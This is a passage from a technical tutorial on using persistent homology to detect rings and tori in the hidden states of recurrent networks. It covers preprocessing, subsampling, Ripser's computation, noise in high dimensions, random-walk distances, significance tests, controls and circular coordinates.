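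The same operation can also hide a ring. Suppose two units follow cos θ and sin θ, and 98 others only fluctuate, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The fluctuations move a state by about 0.01 × √98 = 0.1, which is small compared with the ring's radius of 1. Scaling every unit to a standard deviation of 1 increases the radius to 1.41, but the fluctuations then move a state by about 9.9.

Units with a common range, such as those of a tanh network, are usually best left unscaled. Scaling makes more sense when the columns mix different kinds of quantities, but the analyst should still drop the nearly constant units first.

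### Reducing the number of dimensions

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the states vary most and keeps the first few. Its main benefit is removing noise in the discarded directions. PCA isn't needed for speed, because the barcode computation uses only the distances between states.

The danger is that it can fold the manifold onto itself. Consider the torus

(cos θ₁, sin θ₁, 0.4 cos θ₂, 0.4 sin θ₂)

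whose four directions have variances of 0.5, 0.5, 0.08 and 0.08. Many analysts keep enough components to explain 90% of the variance, which here means three. Without the fourth coordinate, θ₂ and −θ₂ land on the same point. The torus becomes a flattened tube, with Betti numbers 1, 1, 0 instead of 1, 2, 1. A small share of the variance can hold a whole angle, so it's worth repeating the analysis with more components to see whether new holes appear.

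Non-linear methods such as t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbouring points together when they map data, usually into two dimensions. A two-dimensional map can't contain a cavity, and extra dimensions may not help. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) found that UMAP broke the surface of a torus into fragments, which hid the cavity, and left a gap in a noiseless closed curve.

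### Choosing a distance

Euclidean distance is the default, and the stability theorem applies to it directly. Cosine distance compares only the directions of two states from the origin. It is useful when the overall level of activity varies for reasons unrelated to the task, but it can fail in two ways.

If a ring lies in a plane through the origin but doesn't surround the origin, cosine distance flattens it into an arc and the loop disappears. Subtracting the mean state usually fixes this by moving the origin to the middle of the ring. But centring can also create a false loop, because cosine distance ignores how far points are from the origin and so turns a filled disc around it into a ring. States with no hole would then give a long H1 bar, especially after a reduction to two dimensions.

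Graph-based distances use a graph that joins each state to its nearest neighbours. The simplest, the *geodesic distance*, is the length of the shortest path between two states along the graph's edges. It helps when a manifold bends back close to itself, because the path has to follow the manifold. However, a single wrong edge across the gap creates a shortcut between the two sides.

### Why trajectories sample badly

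A recording contains one state per step, however far the state moves in that step, so recorded states are farther apart where the trajectory moves faster. A loop is born only when r reaches the widest gap along it, so the fast stretches determine the r at which it is born.

Suppose a network takes 96 steps to cover one half of a ring of radius 1 and 4 steps to cover the other. Successive states are about 2° apart in the slow half and 45° apart in the fast half, so the loop is born at 0.77. With 100 evenly spaced states, it would be born at 0.06. Recording more laps helps only if they visit new states. Here a lap takes exactly 100 steps, so every later lap repeats the first, and the analyst needs runs from other starting points.

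Random subsampling makes this worse. The fast half has only three states between its ends. If the analyst keeps 20 of the 100 states at random, all three disappear about half the time. When they do, a gap of at least 180° remains and the loop never forms.

### Farthest-point and density-based subsampling

Farthest-point subsampling, also called *maxmin*, avoids this problem. It starts from a random point and repeatedly adds the point farthest from those already chosen, as in the pseudocode in *Outlier-robust subsampling techniques for persistent homology* (2021). On the uneven ring, it selects the isolated fast states early and skips most of the crowded ones.

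It also bounds the error in the barcode. Let R be the distance from the chosen set to the farthest state left out. Every state is then within R of a chosen one, so by the stability theorem the subsample's barcode differs from that of the full recording by at most 2R.

The method's weakness is that it tends to keep outliers, including any stray state in the middle of a ring, because they are far from everything else.

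Density-based subsampling removes outliers by dropping states whose nearest neighbours are far away. On a trajectory, though, states in a fast stretch are also far apart, so they look like outliers. In the example, each of the three fast states is 0.77 from its nearest neighbour, while slow states are 0.03 from theirs. A filter that drops the sparsest 3% of states would remove exactly those three and cut the ring open.

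One way to avoid this is to sample the trajectories more evenly first. The analyst keeps a state only when the trajectory has moved a fixed distance from the last kept state, and adds runs from other starting points until the fast stretches fill in. Low density is then better evidence that a state is an outlier.

### What the computation costs

Subsampling is necessary because the number of simplices grows so quickly, especially when the analyst wants cavities as well as loops.

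| Points | Edges | Triangles (for H1) | Tetrahedra (for H2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 44,850 | 4.5 million | 331 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million | 4.1 × 10¹⁰ |

Storing the tetrahedra on 1,000 points would take 41 gigabytes at one byte each. *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes* (2020) notes that allocating this much memory can become the bottleneck for the computation.

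The standard algorithm writes the boundary map as a matrix. Each simplex has a column that lists its faces, and the columns follow the order in which the simplices appear. The program works from left to right, adding earlier columns to the current one until it is zero or its lowest non-zero entry is in a different row from that of every earlier column. If column j ends with its lowest non-zero entry in row i, simplex i created a hole and simplex j filled it. If column j ends as zero, simplex j created a hole.

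Most of the column reductions are wasted work. Bauer (2019), in *Ripser*, counts 56,050,096 columns for computing H0, H1 and H2 from 192 points, of which only 1,161,471 record the death of a hole. The rest reduce to zero, and those reductions are usually the slow ones.

Ripser, the program Bauer describes, avoids most of the waste by combining several ideas:

- **Clearing.** Once the program knows that simplex i created a hole, it knows that column i will reduce to zero and can skip it. On its own this saves little, because most of the wasted columns belong to tetrahedra and the program never looks at the next dimension up, which would identify them.
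- **Cohomology.** Transposing the matrix and reversing its order gives the same barcode, but the program can now work upwards from low dimensions and needs no columns for tetrahedra. Together with clearing, this reduces the count to 1,161,472.
- **Recomputing instead of storing.** Ripser numbers the simplices by a formula, so it can rebuild any column from the distances when it needs it. It stores only a record of which columns it has added together. Bauer expected this to save memory at the cost of time, but it also turned out to be faster, since reading from memory is slow compared with arithmetic.
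- **Apparent pairs.** A triangle appears at the same distance as its longest edge, so many holes are born and filled at the same instant. Ripser recognises most of these pairs by a local check, without any column additions. In the 192-point example, only 53 of the 18,145 H1 pairs have a bar of non-zero length.

In Bauer's test, Ripser finished this example in 0.66 seconds with 116 megabytes of memory. Four other programs took 11.7 to 596 seconds and used 1.6 to 5.5 gigabytes. Further gains from rewriting the code seem modest. In *CANNs*, a toolkit for studying continuous attractors, He, Tuerhong and colleagues (2026) report that their version written in Rust is on average 1.13 times as fast as standard Ripser.

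### Choosing the maximum dimension and the cut-off

The number of tetrahedra still affects running time in practice. For 1,000 points on a sphere, Damrich and colleagues measured 1.3 seconds for loops alone and an average of 4,687 seconds (78 minutes) when they included cavities. For loops on a circle, doubling the number of points from 1,000 to 2,000 raised the time from 12 to 117 seconds.

An analyst might therefore compute H1 on about 1,000 points and H2 on a few hundred. When H1 shows two long bars, H2 can tell a torus from a figure of eight. H2 is also needed when H1 shows no long bars, because a sphere has no loops for H1 to detect.

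A cut-off on r also saves time. By default, Ripser stops at the smallest distance at which some point is joined to all the others, because no hole can survive beyond it. Stopping earlier allows much larger samples. Bauer processed 50,000 points on a torus in 117 seconds with a cut-off of 0.15. However, any hole still open at the cut-off has no recorded death.

Ripser also lets the user choose between arithmetic modulo 2, as in the definition of the boundary map above, and arithmetic modulo a larger prime. The choice rarely changes the result, but it matters for twisted shapes. For example, a Klein bottle, a closed surface with only one side, has Betti numbers 1, 2, 1 modulo 2, the same as a torus, but 1, 1, 0 modulo 3.

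### How noise in many dimensions hides a loop

The stability theorem limits how much small displacements of the states can change the barcode, but in a large state space, small errors on each axis add up to a large displacement. For example, adding independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each axis typically moves a state on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions by 0.25 × √50 ≈ 1.77. This is more than the radius, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop will appear in the barcode.

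A short calculation shows what goes wrong. If two states are δ apart without noise, then with noise of standard deviation σ on each of D axes their expected squared distance is

δ² + 2σ²D

The second term is 6.25 here, whatever the value of δ, so close neighbours end up about 2.5 apart instead of nearly 0. The distance between states 120° apart, which determines where the bar ends, rises from 1.73 to about 3.04. Even if every distance took its expected value, the bar's length would shrink from 1.73 to 0.54. Individual distances also scatter around these values, by 0.25 to 0.3 according to Damrich and colleagues' variance formula. With half a million pairs of states, many distances fall well below their expected value and create shortcuts.

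In two dimensions, noise shortens the bar by pushing some states into the middle of the circle. In 50 dimensions the middle stays empty, but the loop is still lost because all distances become similar. In Damrich and colleagues' diagrams, the loop's point moves in among the spurious features near the diagonal.

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams*, Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues (2024) studied the limit in which the number of dimensions grows while the number of data points stays fixed. They proved that, for loops and higher holes in the Vietoris–Rips complex, the points of the diagram move ever farther from their true positions but stay within a bounded distance of the diagonal. The Čech complex, built from overlapping balls, behaves worse, because the mismatch between the true and observed diagrams grows without limit.

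The difference makes sense if noise puts all points at nearly the same distance L from one another. In a Vietoris–Rips complex, edges and triangles then appear at almost the same scale, so noise produces only short bars. In a Čech complex, the balls around three points meet in pairs at radius 0.50 L, but all three share a point only at radius 0.58 L. Noise can therefore create bars whose length grows with L, and L grows as √D.

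How far this applies to a trained network depends on what counts as noise. A simulated network has no measurement error, but its states may vary with parts of the input the analyst is not studying. This variation tends to be correlated across units, whereas the noise in these calculations is independent. An analyst can gauge the problem by holding the variable of interest fixed, letting everything else vary, and comparing the spread of the states with the size of the suspected ring.

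### Removing the noise with PCA

PCA is an obvious remedy. In the example, the variance is about 0.56 along each of the circle's two directions and about 0.06 along each of the other 48, so with 1,000 states the first two components recover the plane of the circle well. The typical displacement within that plane is 0.25 × √2 = 0.35, which leaves the loop visible.

Hiraoka and colleagues studied *normalised PCA*, a variant that also rescales each component to the same size. They proved that the distance between the true and observed points of the diagram then stays bounded as the number of dimensions grows. This bound doesn't imply that a real loop remains detectable, because their proof shows that the barcode of the reduced data approaches that of reduced pure noise in the same limit. The limit also assumes more dimensions than points, which fits a few hundred states from a layer with thousands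 of units but not thousands of states from a network with 64 units.

Normalising gave no consistent benefit when Damrich and colleagues tried both versions. PCA worked about as well as their own method on a circle but less well on two linked circles and on a pinched loop. It also required the right number of components, because extra components let noise back in and too few distorted the shape. When the manifold is unknown, that number is part of what the analyst wants to find out.

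### Distances from random walks

Damrich and colleagues instead use nearest neighbours, which remain informative when distances do not. In the noisy circle, states on the same side are still closer on average, at about 2.5 apart, than states on opposite sides, at about 3.2. They build a graph that joins two states if either is among the k nearest neighbours of the other, then define distance by random walks on this graph.

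*Effective resistance* treats every edge as a one-ohm resistor and measures the resistance between two nodes. In terms of random walks, it is

R(i, j) = (H(i, j) + H(j, i)) / vol

where H(i, j) is the average number of steps that a random walker starting at i needs to reach j, and vol is the sum of the *degrees*, the numbers of edges at each node. In large graphs this quantity approaches 1/deg(i) + 1/deg(j), which says nothing about the shape. Damrich and colleagues therefore use a correction due to Ulrike von Luxburg and co-workers:

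R(i, j) − 1/deg(i) − 1/deg(j) + 2a(i, j) / (deg(i) deg(j))

where a(i, j) is 1 if an edge joins the two nodes and 0 otherwise.

Resistance is robust to stray edges because it depends on all the routes between two nodes. Suppose the shortest path between two distant nodes takes 20 steps, but there are so many parallel routes that the resistance is only 0.2 ohms. A stray edge between them cuts the shortest path to 1 step, but it only lowers the resistance to 0.17 ohms, because it acts as a one-ohm resistor in parallel with the other routes.

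*Diffusion distance* compares where two random walkers are likely to be after t steps. Let P be the matrix of step probabilities, so that row i of Pᵗ gives the position probabilities of a walker that started at i. The distance is

√vol × ‖ (row i of Pᵗ − row j of Pᵗ) D^(−1/2) ‖

where D is now the diagonal matrix of degrees. Two walkers on the same side of a ring soon have similar probabilities, while two on opposite sides remain different for a long time. The corrected effective resistance turns out to be a sum of squared diffusion distances over all but the shortest times, so it needs no choice of t.

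Both distances suppress noise by giving less weight to patterns that vary sharply across the graph. Any set of values on the graph is a sum of eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, and each eigenvector has an eigenvalue μ that is small when the eigenvector varies smoothly. On a ring, the smoothest eigenvectors after the constant one are cos θ and sin θ, which are the coordinates needed to draw the ring. Diffusion distance multiplies each eigenvector by (1 − μ)ᵗ. With t = 8, this factor is 0.92 for μ = 0.01 and 0.004 for μ = 0.5, so the rough eigenvectors, which contain most of the noise, almost vanish. Effective resistance uses the factor (1 − μ)/√μ, which is 9.9 and 0.7 for the same two eigenvalues, so it suppresses the rough eigenvectors less strongly.

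### The benchmark

Damrich and colleagues compared Euclidean distance with twelve alternatives on a circle, two linked circles, a pinched loop, a sphere and a torus. They sampled 1,000 points from each shape, placed them in up to 50 dimensions and added noise of up to 0.35 per axis. For a shape with m holes of a given dimension, their score is the difference in length between the m-th longest bar and the next longest, divided by the length of the m-th. A score of 1 means that only the true holes appear. They set the score to zero if every hole's death was less than 1.25 times its birth. Their results for the circle in 50 dimensions follow.

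| Distance | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | Straight line | Score falls to zero at noise of about 0.2 |
| Fermat | Shortest path on which long hops cost extra | No improvement |
| Distance-to-measure | Penalises points with distant neighbours | Score falls to zero at about 0.15 |
| Geodesic, core distance, t-SNE and UMAP graph weights | Use neighbours in other ways | Slightly better than Euclidean |
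| Distance in a flat t-SNE or UMAP map | Measures after drawing the map | Very good |
| Effective resistance, diffusion distance, Laplacian Eigenmaps | Use the smooth patterns of the graph | Near-perfect up to about 0.3 |

The 1.25 rule somewhat understates how well Euclidean distance performs. In the calculation above, the expected death-to-birth ratio at noise of 0.25 is 3.04/2.5 = 1.22, so even an undisturbed loop would score zero. But the rule alone doesn't cause the failure, because the loop also disappears from diagrams drawn without it. The researchers chose the best settings for each method knowing the right answer, but this can't explain the advantage of effective resistance, because they tried only two settings for it, compared with 24 for distance-to-measure.

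The random-walk distances also scored higher than the alternatives on measured data, in six single-cell gene-expression datasets all known to contain cycles. One dataset follows the malaria parasite, which has one cycle in red blood cells and another between human and mosquito. Effective resistance and diffusion distance both detected the two loops with scores above 0.9, while the usual correlation distance failed to detect them.

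The torus was an exception. With 1,000 points, effective resistance did no better than Euclidean distance, and diffusion distance did worse. Both outperformed Euclidean distance again with denser sampling, but detecting a torus also requires H2, where extra points add the most computation. This is a limitation for anyone looking for two independent angles in a network. Damrich and colleagues suggest computing the graph distances on all the points and subsampling afterwards, but leave this for future work.

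Random-walk distances also fail with enough dimensions, although they tolerate more than ten times as many as Euclidean distance does. No theorem yet guarantees that they work. Doubling every distance between states leaves the neighbour graph unchanged, so a bar's length no longer measures how large a ring is in state space. The graph also depends on sampling density. Evening out the trajectories therefore matters here as well, because a fast stretch of an uneven trajectory may have so few edges that it looks like a break.

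Computing effective resistance adds negligible time. For 1,000 points, it took 0.17 seconds, while the barcode took 12 seconds. Corrected effective resistance can violate the triangle inequality, but a Vietoris–Rips complex doesn't require distances to satisfy it. *Topological data analysis using persistent discrete homology* (2025) describes an alternative for such non-metric data that fills in four-sided cycles as well as triangles, and reports that it resists noise better than the Vietoris–Rips complex on these data.

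Damrich and colleagues expect their method to help with the activations of artificial networks but did not test it on any. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) has since used effective resistance to look for underrepresented regions in an embedding space. For the hidden states of a recurrent network, it seems sensible to compute the barcode with both Euclidean distance and effective resistance. If a loop appears only with effective resistance, noise or a poorly chosen k could be the reason.

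### Settings to report

Another researcher can reproduce a barcode only if the analyst reports:

- the number of runs, states and units, the type of run, the inputs and the number of steps discarded
- any centring or scaling, and any units left out
- the method of dimension reduction, the number of components, and whether the holes change when more are kept
- the distance, with k and t for graph-based distances and the version of effective resistance
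- the subsampling method, the number of points kept, the largest distance from a discarded state to a kept one, and the share of states removed as outliers
- the type of complex, and whether scale means distance or radius
- the maximum dimension, the cut-off on r and the arithmetic used
- the software and its version
- the number of repeats with different random seeds, and how much the long bars varied between them

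## Deciding which holes are real

Any finite sample contains some holes by accident. Bauer's 192-point example had 53 H1 bars of non-zero length, and even twelve evenly spaced points on a circle gave three bars for cavities that a circle doesn't have. No fixed length separates accidental bars from those of real holes, because bar length scales with the size of the shape. The cutoff would also depend on sampling density, since denser sampling shortens the accidental bars and slightly lengthens those of real loops.

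### The gap between long and short bars

The simplest rule is to sort the bars by length, look for a large drop, and count the bars above it. This works for a single ring with little noise, but it can miscount when a shape has holes of different sizes.

The two loops of the torus from the previous section, with radii 1 and 0.4, fill in at 1.73 and 0.69. If both are born at 0.2, their bars are 1.53 and 0.49 long. If the longest accidental bar is 0.15, the largest drop in length comes after the first bar, and the rule reports a ring. The relative score from Damrich and colleagues' benchmark, where the number of holes was known, is 0.68 for one loop and 0.69 for two, too close to choose between them.

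An analyst also can't tell from the size of a gap how often a shape without holes would produce one that large.

### Confidence bands

The stability theorem can be used to attach an error rate to the decision about which holes are real. In *Confidence sets for persistence diagrams*, Fasy, Lecci and colleagues (2013) look for a distance c such that, with 95% probability, every point of the true shape lies within c of a recorded state. If scale is measured as distance, both ends of each Vietoris–Rips bar are then within 2c of their true positions. A bar no longer than 4c could have a true length of zero, so they treat it as noise. On a persistence diagram, these bars appear as points in a band along the diagonal.

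Because the true shape is unknown, the analyst uses the full recording in its place and compares small random subsamples with the recording. For each subsample, the analyst measures the distance from every left-out state to the nearest kept one and records the largest. The estimate of c is twice the distance that only 5% of subsamples exceed.

This estimate is conservative. For 1,000 states spaced evenly on a ring of radius 1 and subsamples of 100, c is about 0.45, so a bar must be longer than 1.8 to count. The ring's bar is 1.73 long, so it does not count. Larger subsamples would narrow the band, but the theory requires them to be small compared with n/ln n, which is only 145 here. With 10,000 states and subsamples of 500, the required length falls to about 0.45, well below the length of the ring's bar.

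*On the Bootstrap for Persistence Diagrams and Landscapes* (2013) derives confidence sets by resampling the data with replacement. *Bayesian estimation of topological features of persistence diagrams* (2022) points out that a variant, the bottleneck bootstrap, can give loops and cavities separate thresholds. In an example from *The accumulated persistence function, a new useful functional summary statistic* (2016), a 95% bootstrap region computed from 300 points picked out both loops of a two-loop shape and nothing else.

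Fasy and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the points with a smoothed estimate of their density, which tolerates outliers such as one stray state in the middle of a ring. However, its error scales as 1/√(n hᴰ), where h is the width of the smoothing and D the number of axes. With h = 0.5 and 50 units (D = 50), hᴰ is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the method is practical only after reducing the data to a few dimensions.

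All these bands assume that the states are independent draws from one distribution. The distance-based version also assumes a closed manifold with no sparsely sampled regions, although Fasy and colleagues suspect that the manifold condition is stronger than necessary. Sparse sampling is a concern for trajectories because they have fewer samples where the system moves fast. Fasy and colleagues call one of their alternative methods, which uses the lowest density anywhere on the shape, "a disaster" if even a small region is thinly sampled.

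### A common distribution for accidental bars

In *A universal null-distribution for topological data analysis*, Bobrowski and Skraba (2023) measure each bar by the ratio q = death/birth instead of its length. The ratio doesn't change when the whole shape is rescaled, and it gives less weight to loops formed by outliers. In one of their examples, a loop among outliers runs from 2 to 4 and a loop in a dense region runs from 0.2 to 0.675. The outlier loop's bar is about four times as long, but its ratio is 2, compared with 3.375 for the dense loop.

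Their claim is that the ratios of accidental bars follow the same distribution for almost any point cloud, after one adjustment:

ℓ = A ln(ln q) + B

p = exp(−e^ℓ)

Here A is 1 for a Vietoris–Rips complex and ½ for a Čech complex. B, the only parameter that has to be computed from the data, is −0.577 minus A times the average of ln(ln q) over all bars of the same dimension. The p-value is the probability that an accidental bar has a ratio of at least q. For a Vietoris–Rips complex it simplifies to q raised to the power −e^B. Components are excluded because they are all born at zero.

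Suppose a barcode has 100 H1 bars and the average of ln(ln q) is −2.6. Then B = −0.577 + 2.6 = 2.023. A bar from 0.40 to 1.60 has q = 4, so ln(ln 4) = 0.327, ℓ = 2.35 and p = exp(−10.5), or about 0.00003. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 100 bars at or below 5%, the *Bonferroni correction* requires p < 0.05/100 = 0.0005 for each bar, so this bar passes. A ring sampled so unevenly that its loop appears only at 0.77 would fail, with q = 2.25 and p = 0.002.

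In this example, a bar is significant once q exceeds 2.73. This threshold helps when the analyst has stopped the computation early, because a loop born at 0.40 is already significant if it is still open at 1.09, no matter when it would close. Using this approach on 50,000 points from a torus, Bobrowski and Skraba did not need about 80% of the edges.

Experiments support the law, but there is no proof, and *A Null Model for Mapper Subtype Claims* (2026) still says that the ratios "may converge" to it. The ratios fitted the law in samples from boxes, spheres, tori and Klein bottles, from distributions as heavy-tailed as the Cauchy, and in image patches, a speech recording and sentence embeddings. The fit was slightly worse in the tail, which Bobrowski and Skraba attribute to slow convergence. A Bonferroni threshold lies in the tail, so very small p-values deserve some caution.

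The preprint *On the Universality of Random Persistence Diagrams* (2022) also tests the method on a ring-shaped band with a strip cut out. Points sampled from this shape still form a long-lived loop, although the shape has no hole. With 1,000 points, the test correctly rejected the loop once the cut was about 0.15 wide, because the cut delays the loop's birth. When the cut was very narrow, the test often classified the loop as real.

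The law fails for evenly spaced points, such as a slightly disturbed grid, and this matters for recordings of networks. Farthest-point subsampling is designed to spread points evenly, so an analyst who uses it probably shouldn't rely on these p-values. Points recorded from a ring traversed at constant speed are also evenly spaced.

The formula also estimates B from the barcode itself, which assumes that nearly all the bars are accidental. Bobrowski and Skraba's barcodes had thousands to millions of bars, but a clean simulated ring may have only one. The average is then that bar's own value, so ℓ is always −0.577, p is always 0.57, and the test can't detect the ring however clear it is.

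### Shuffled data

*A roadmap for the computation of persistent homology* lists comparison with a null model among the common needs of applied work. The analyst can build one by shuffling the recording. Each shuffle gives a new barcode, and the p-value is the share of barcodes, counting the original, whose longest bar is at least as long as the observed one. (A more elaborate option, in *Modeling of Persistent Homology* (2017), simulates replicate persistence diagrams and compares the longest bars with those.)

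The conclusion the test supports depends on what the shuffle preserves. Shuffling each unit's values separately over time keeps the range of every unit but destroys all relations between units. A small p-value is then evidence only that the units are related, which is true of almost any network. A stricter null draws states from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariances as the recording. It tests whether a cloud that varies most in the same directions, but has no hole built in, would give a bar as long as the recording's.

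Shifting each unit in time by a random amount keeps its rhythm as well as its range, but this test can fail badly on periodic data. If two units follow cosines of the same period, any shift gives two more cosines of that period, which usually trace another loop. If the units start a sixth of a period apart, about a third of all shifts give a rounder ellipse with a longer bar, so a real loop gets a p-value of about 0.33.

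### Successive states are not independent draws

Consecutive states of a trajectory are close together because the network moved from one to the next, so resampling them as if they were independent overstates how much information the recording contains. If a network repeats a lap of 100 steps exactly ten times, a random subsample of 100 of the 1,000 recorded states includes about 65 of the 100 distinct ones. If the lap were recorded only once, a subsample of the same fraction would include 10. The repetition makes the confidence band much too narrow.

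Resampling also can't reveal a part of the manifold that the run never visited. If the run is too short, a torus may look like a loop in every resample.

A standard way to handle dependence in a time series is to resample blocks of consecutive values. *Topological signatures of periodic-like signals* (2023) does this for topological summaries of a single signal, assuming that dependence within the randomness decays exponentially with separation in time. A noisy network might satisfy this condition, but a noiseless rotation doesn't, because its present angle determines every later one. Networks can usually generate more data easily, so it is better to start many runs independently and resample whole runs.

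Bobrowski and Skraba's ratios are less sensitive to this problem. Their law also fitted points along a continuous-time random walk and a Lorenz trajectory. Neither is a regular rotation, so the result doesn't show whether the law holds for rings and tori.

### Controls for trained networks

Every test so far checks whether a hole could be an accident of sampling. A hole can pass all of them and still have nothing to do with training, and ruling that out requires other networks and other recordings.

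| Control | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| The same architecture, untrained, with the same inputs | Random recurrent weights produce the hole anyway |
| Trained weights in shuffled positions | The hole comes from the size of the weights, not their arrangement |
| Delay vectors of the input alone | The hole was already in the input |
| Several training seeds | The hole is an accident of one starting point |
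| A sweep of preprocessing settings | The hole comes from the scaling, dimension reduction, distance or subsampling |

The untrained network is the most important control for driven runs, since the embedding theorems predict that its states will often copy the shape of its input. But it doesn't control for the size of the recurrent weights, which tends to grow during training and can change the shape of the states by itself. Shuffling the trained weights controls for this because it preserves their sizes.

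How much the input control shows depends on the task. If the network receives only a turning speed and has to add it up, the input has no ring to copy. A ring of states is then much stronger evidence that the network computes the angle than it would be if the input already contained a ring.

With several seeds, the analyst can compare trained and untrained networks as groups. *Hypothesis Testing for Topological Data Analysis* (2013) describes a randomisation test that measures how much the persistence diagrams differ within each group, then repeats the measurement for every other way of dividing the same diagrams into two groups. If training makes no difference, the differences within the real groups should be similar to those in the other divisions. Three networks per group are too few, since there are only ten possible divisions and the smallest p-value is 0.1. Four per group give 35 divisions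 and a smallest p-value of 0.03. Each network counts once, however many states it contributes, so dependence between successive states doesn't invalidate the test.

A significant difference doesn't show which hole changed, and it may only reflect the difference in scale that usually exists between trained and untrained networks. Rescaling the states to a common size first, or comparing ratios, helps remove this effect.

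An analyst who varies the preprocessing settings to check for artefacts should report every setting tried. Choosing the setting with the clearest loop makes it more likely that the reported loop is an artefact.

### One clear ring and one uncertain torus

The last experiment of O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella shows how much an analyst can learn from a barcode alone. They trained an 8-unit network to predict a signal driven by a circle and a 12-unit network to predict one driven by a torus. From each network, they sampled 300 hidden states at random and, separately, 300 consecutive ones.

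The circle network gave a single dominant H1 bar with both kinds of sample. The reported gap to the next bar is infinite, which presumably means there was no next bar. The first two principal components explained 99.5% of the variance, and a plot of them shows a ring along which the driving angle changes smoothly. This is good evidence that the states form a ring.

The researchers claim that trained networks have the expected topology, and this one network supports that claim for the circle. The experiment includes no untrained network for comparison, so the result isn't evidence that training produced the ring.

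The torus network is harder to judge. A clean torus has two long H1 bars and one long H2 bar. The random sample gave 67 H1 bars and 8 H2 bars, with modest gaps between their lengths, which O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella call consistent with a torus. The total number of bars is weak evidence, because dozens of accidental loops are normal in a sample of this size. The evidence has to come from the lengths, and the gaps are too modest to clearly distinguish two loops and one cavity from the rest.

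Plots of the principal components give better evidence for the torus than the barcode does. One driving angle varies across the first and second components, and the other varies across the first and third. This shows that the states contain both angles, but not that they form a closed surface without folds or tears.

O'Reilly-Shah and Selvitella attribute the modest gaps to the small sample and to low-dimensional PCA projections, and both explanations are plausible. On a torus with radii 1 and 0.4, 300 random states leave some empty patches with a radius of about 0.35. The complex can't fill these patches and close the surface until the distance reaches at least 0.6. The smaller loop fills in at 0.69, which soon destroys the cavity, so even a perfect torus of this shape would give an H2 bar only about 0.1 long.

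With little extra effort, the analyst could improve the experiment by recording several thousand states from many starting points, using all 12 units without PCA, and choosing 300 states by farthest-point subsampling. On the same torus, this leaves no unsampled patch with a radius above about 0.25, and the surface closes by a scale of about 0.5. Two H1 bars clearly longer than the third, and one H2 bar clearly longer than the second, would then be evidence for a torus. If the cavity were still missing in larger samples and for several training seeds, a torus would be doubtful.

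Running the same analysis on an untrained 12-unit network would answer the separate question of what training contributed.

### When short bars are worth keeping

Treating short bars as noise is a convention, and some researchers question it. Fasy and colleagues remark that some points near the diagonal of a persistence diagram, which correspond to short bars, "may represent interesting structure". Short bars depend on the local arrangement of points, so in principle they carry information about density and curvature that Betti numbers don't capture.

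Sampling density is the easier case. Short bars begin at about the distance between neighbouring points. Doubling the number of points on a surface shortens both that distance and the short bars by a factor of about √2. In a recording, slow stretches of a trajectory produce short bars at small distances and fast stretches at larger ones.

Curvature changes the ratio between the distance at which a loop fills in and the distance at which it forms. Consider four points spaced 90 degrees apart around a centre, each 0.5 from it, with all distances measured along the surface. On a flat surface, neighbouring points join at 0.707 to form a loop, and opposite points join at 1 to fill it in, which gives a ratio of 1.414. On a sphere of radius 1, neighbours are slightly closer together and the ratio rises to 1.446. On a saddle-shaped surface with the opposite curvature, it falls to 1.387. A single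 bar is not enough to detect such a difference, but an average over many bars might be.

The effect fades quickly as the sample gets denser. If the four points are only 0.05 from the centre, the ratio on the sphere is 1.4145, almost the same as on a flat surface. This is consistent with Bobrowski and Skraba's finding that, for large independent samples, the distribution of ratios depended on the dimension of the shape but not otherwise on the shape or on how the points were distributed over it. The ratios of short bars could therefore help to distinguish a curve from a surface, but in a dense sample they give little information about curvature. The effect disappears in this example if distances are measured in a straight line, because the four points on the sphere form a flat square.

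An analyst counting holes can ignore short bars, with one exception. If one of two angles has a small amplitude, its loop is real but its bar is short. Such a bar should reappear in every training seed and lengthen relative to the accidental bars as the sample gets denser.

Short bars are more useful for comparing systems with the same Betti numbers. The recordings being compared need the same number of states, scaling and subsampling, since each of these changes the short bars. The speed of the motion also changes them, because it affects the density of states. If a difference in short bars disappears after the analyst spaces the states evenly along each trajectory, it came from speed and not from the shape of the manifold.

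## Finding out what variable a loop or torus represents

A long H1 bar is evidence that the states form a loop, but it doesn't identify the quantity that changes around the loop. A driving angle, the phase of a repeated movement and a remembered direction could all give the same bar. To tell them apart, the analyst can assign an angle to every recorded state and compare these angles with known variables.

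*Cohomology*, the counterpart of homology, assigns a number to every edge of the complex, and from these numbers one can compute an angle for each state. Homology doesn't supply the angles directly, because a cycle is only a closed path through some of the states. *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (de Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2009) describes the method, which uses an algorithm by Dmitriy Morozov, a co-author of the 2011 journal version.

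### Changes in angle along edges

Let α(ab) be the change in angle from state a to state b, measured in full turns. For the changes to be consistent, they have to cancel around every filled triangle:

α(ab) + α(bc) − α(ac) = 0

An assignment with this property is a *cocycle*. One way to make a cocycle is to give every state a height f and set α(ab) = f(b) − f(a). The changes then add up to zero around any closed path, and the cocycle is called a *coboundary*. The rises of the steps on a spiral staircase behave like a cocycle that is not a coboundary, because one lap around the centre ends a floor higher. Such a cocycle can exist only if the complex has an unfilled loop. Dividing the cocycles by the coboundaries gives the first cohomology group, which has the same barcode as H1.

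De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson's method then takes five steps:

1. Compute persistent cohomology modulo a prime such as 47 and pick a long bar. The program returns a cocycle whose edge values are remainders from 0 to 46. (Whole numbers would be more natural, but over the integers the result need not split into separate bars.)
2. Choose a distance r within the bar and keep the complex at that distance.
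3. Replace each remainder with the integer closest to zero that has the same remainder, so that 46 becomes −1. Check that the changes still cancel around every triangle.
4. Find the heights f that minimise the sum of (α(ab) + f(b) − f(a))² over all edges.
5. Take the fractional part of f(a) as the angle of state a, in turns.

The third step can fail because the integers around a triangle might add up to 47 instead of 0. A correction usually exists, except when the complex has a kind of twist called torsion. *Density-Robust Spherical Coordinates from Persistent Cohomology* (2026) notes that this problem can affect only finitely many primes. De Silva and Vejdemo-Johansson never needed a correction in their examples. Arithmetic modulo 2 is fine for most barcodes but a poor choice here, because +1 and −1 leave the same remainder and the direction of the change is lost.

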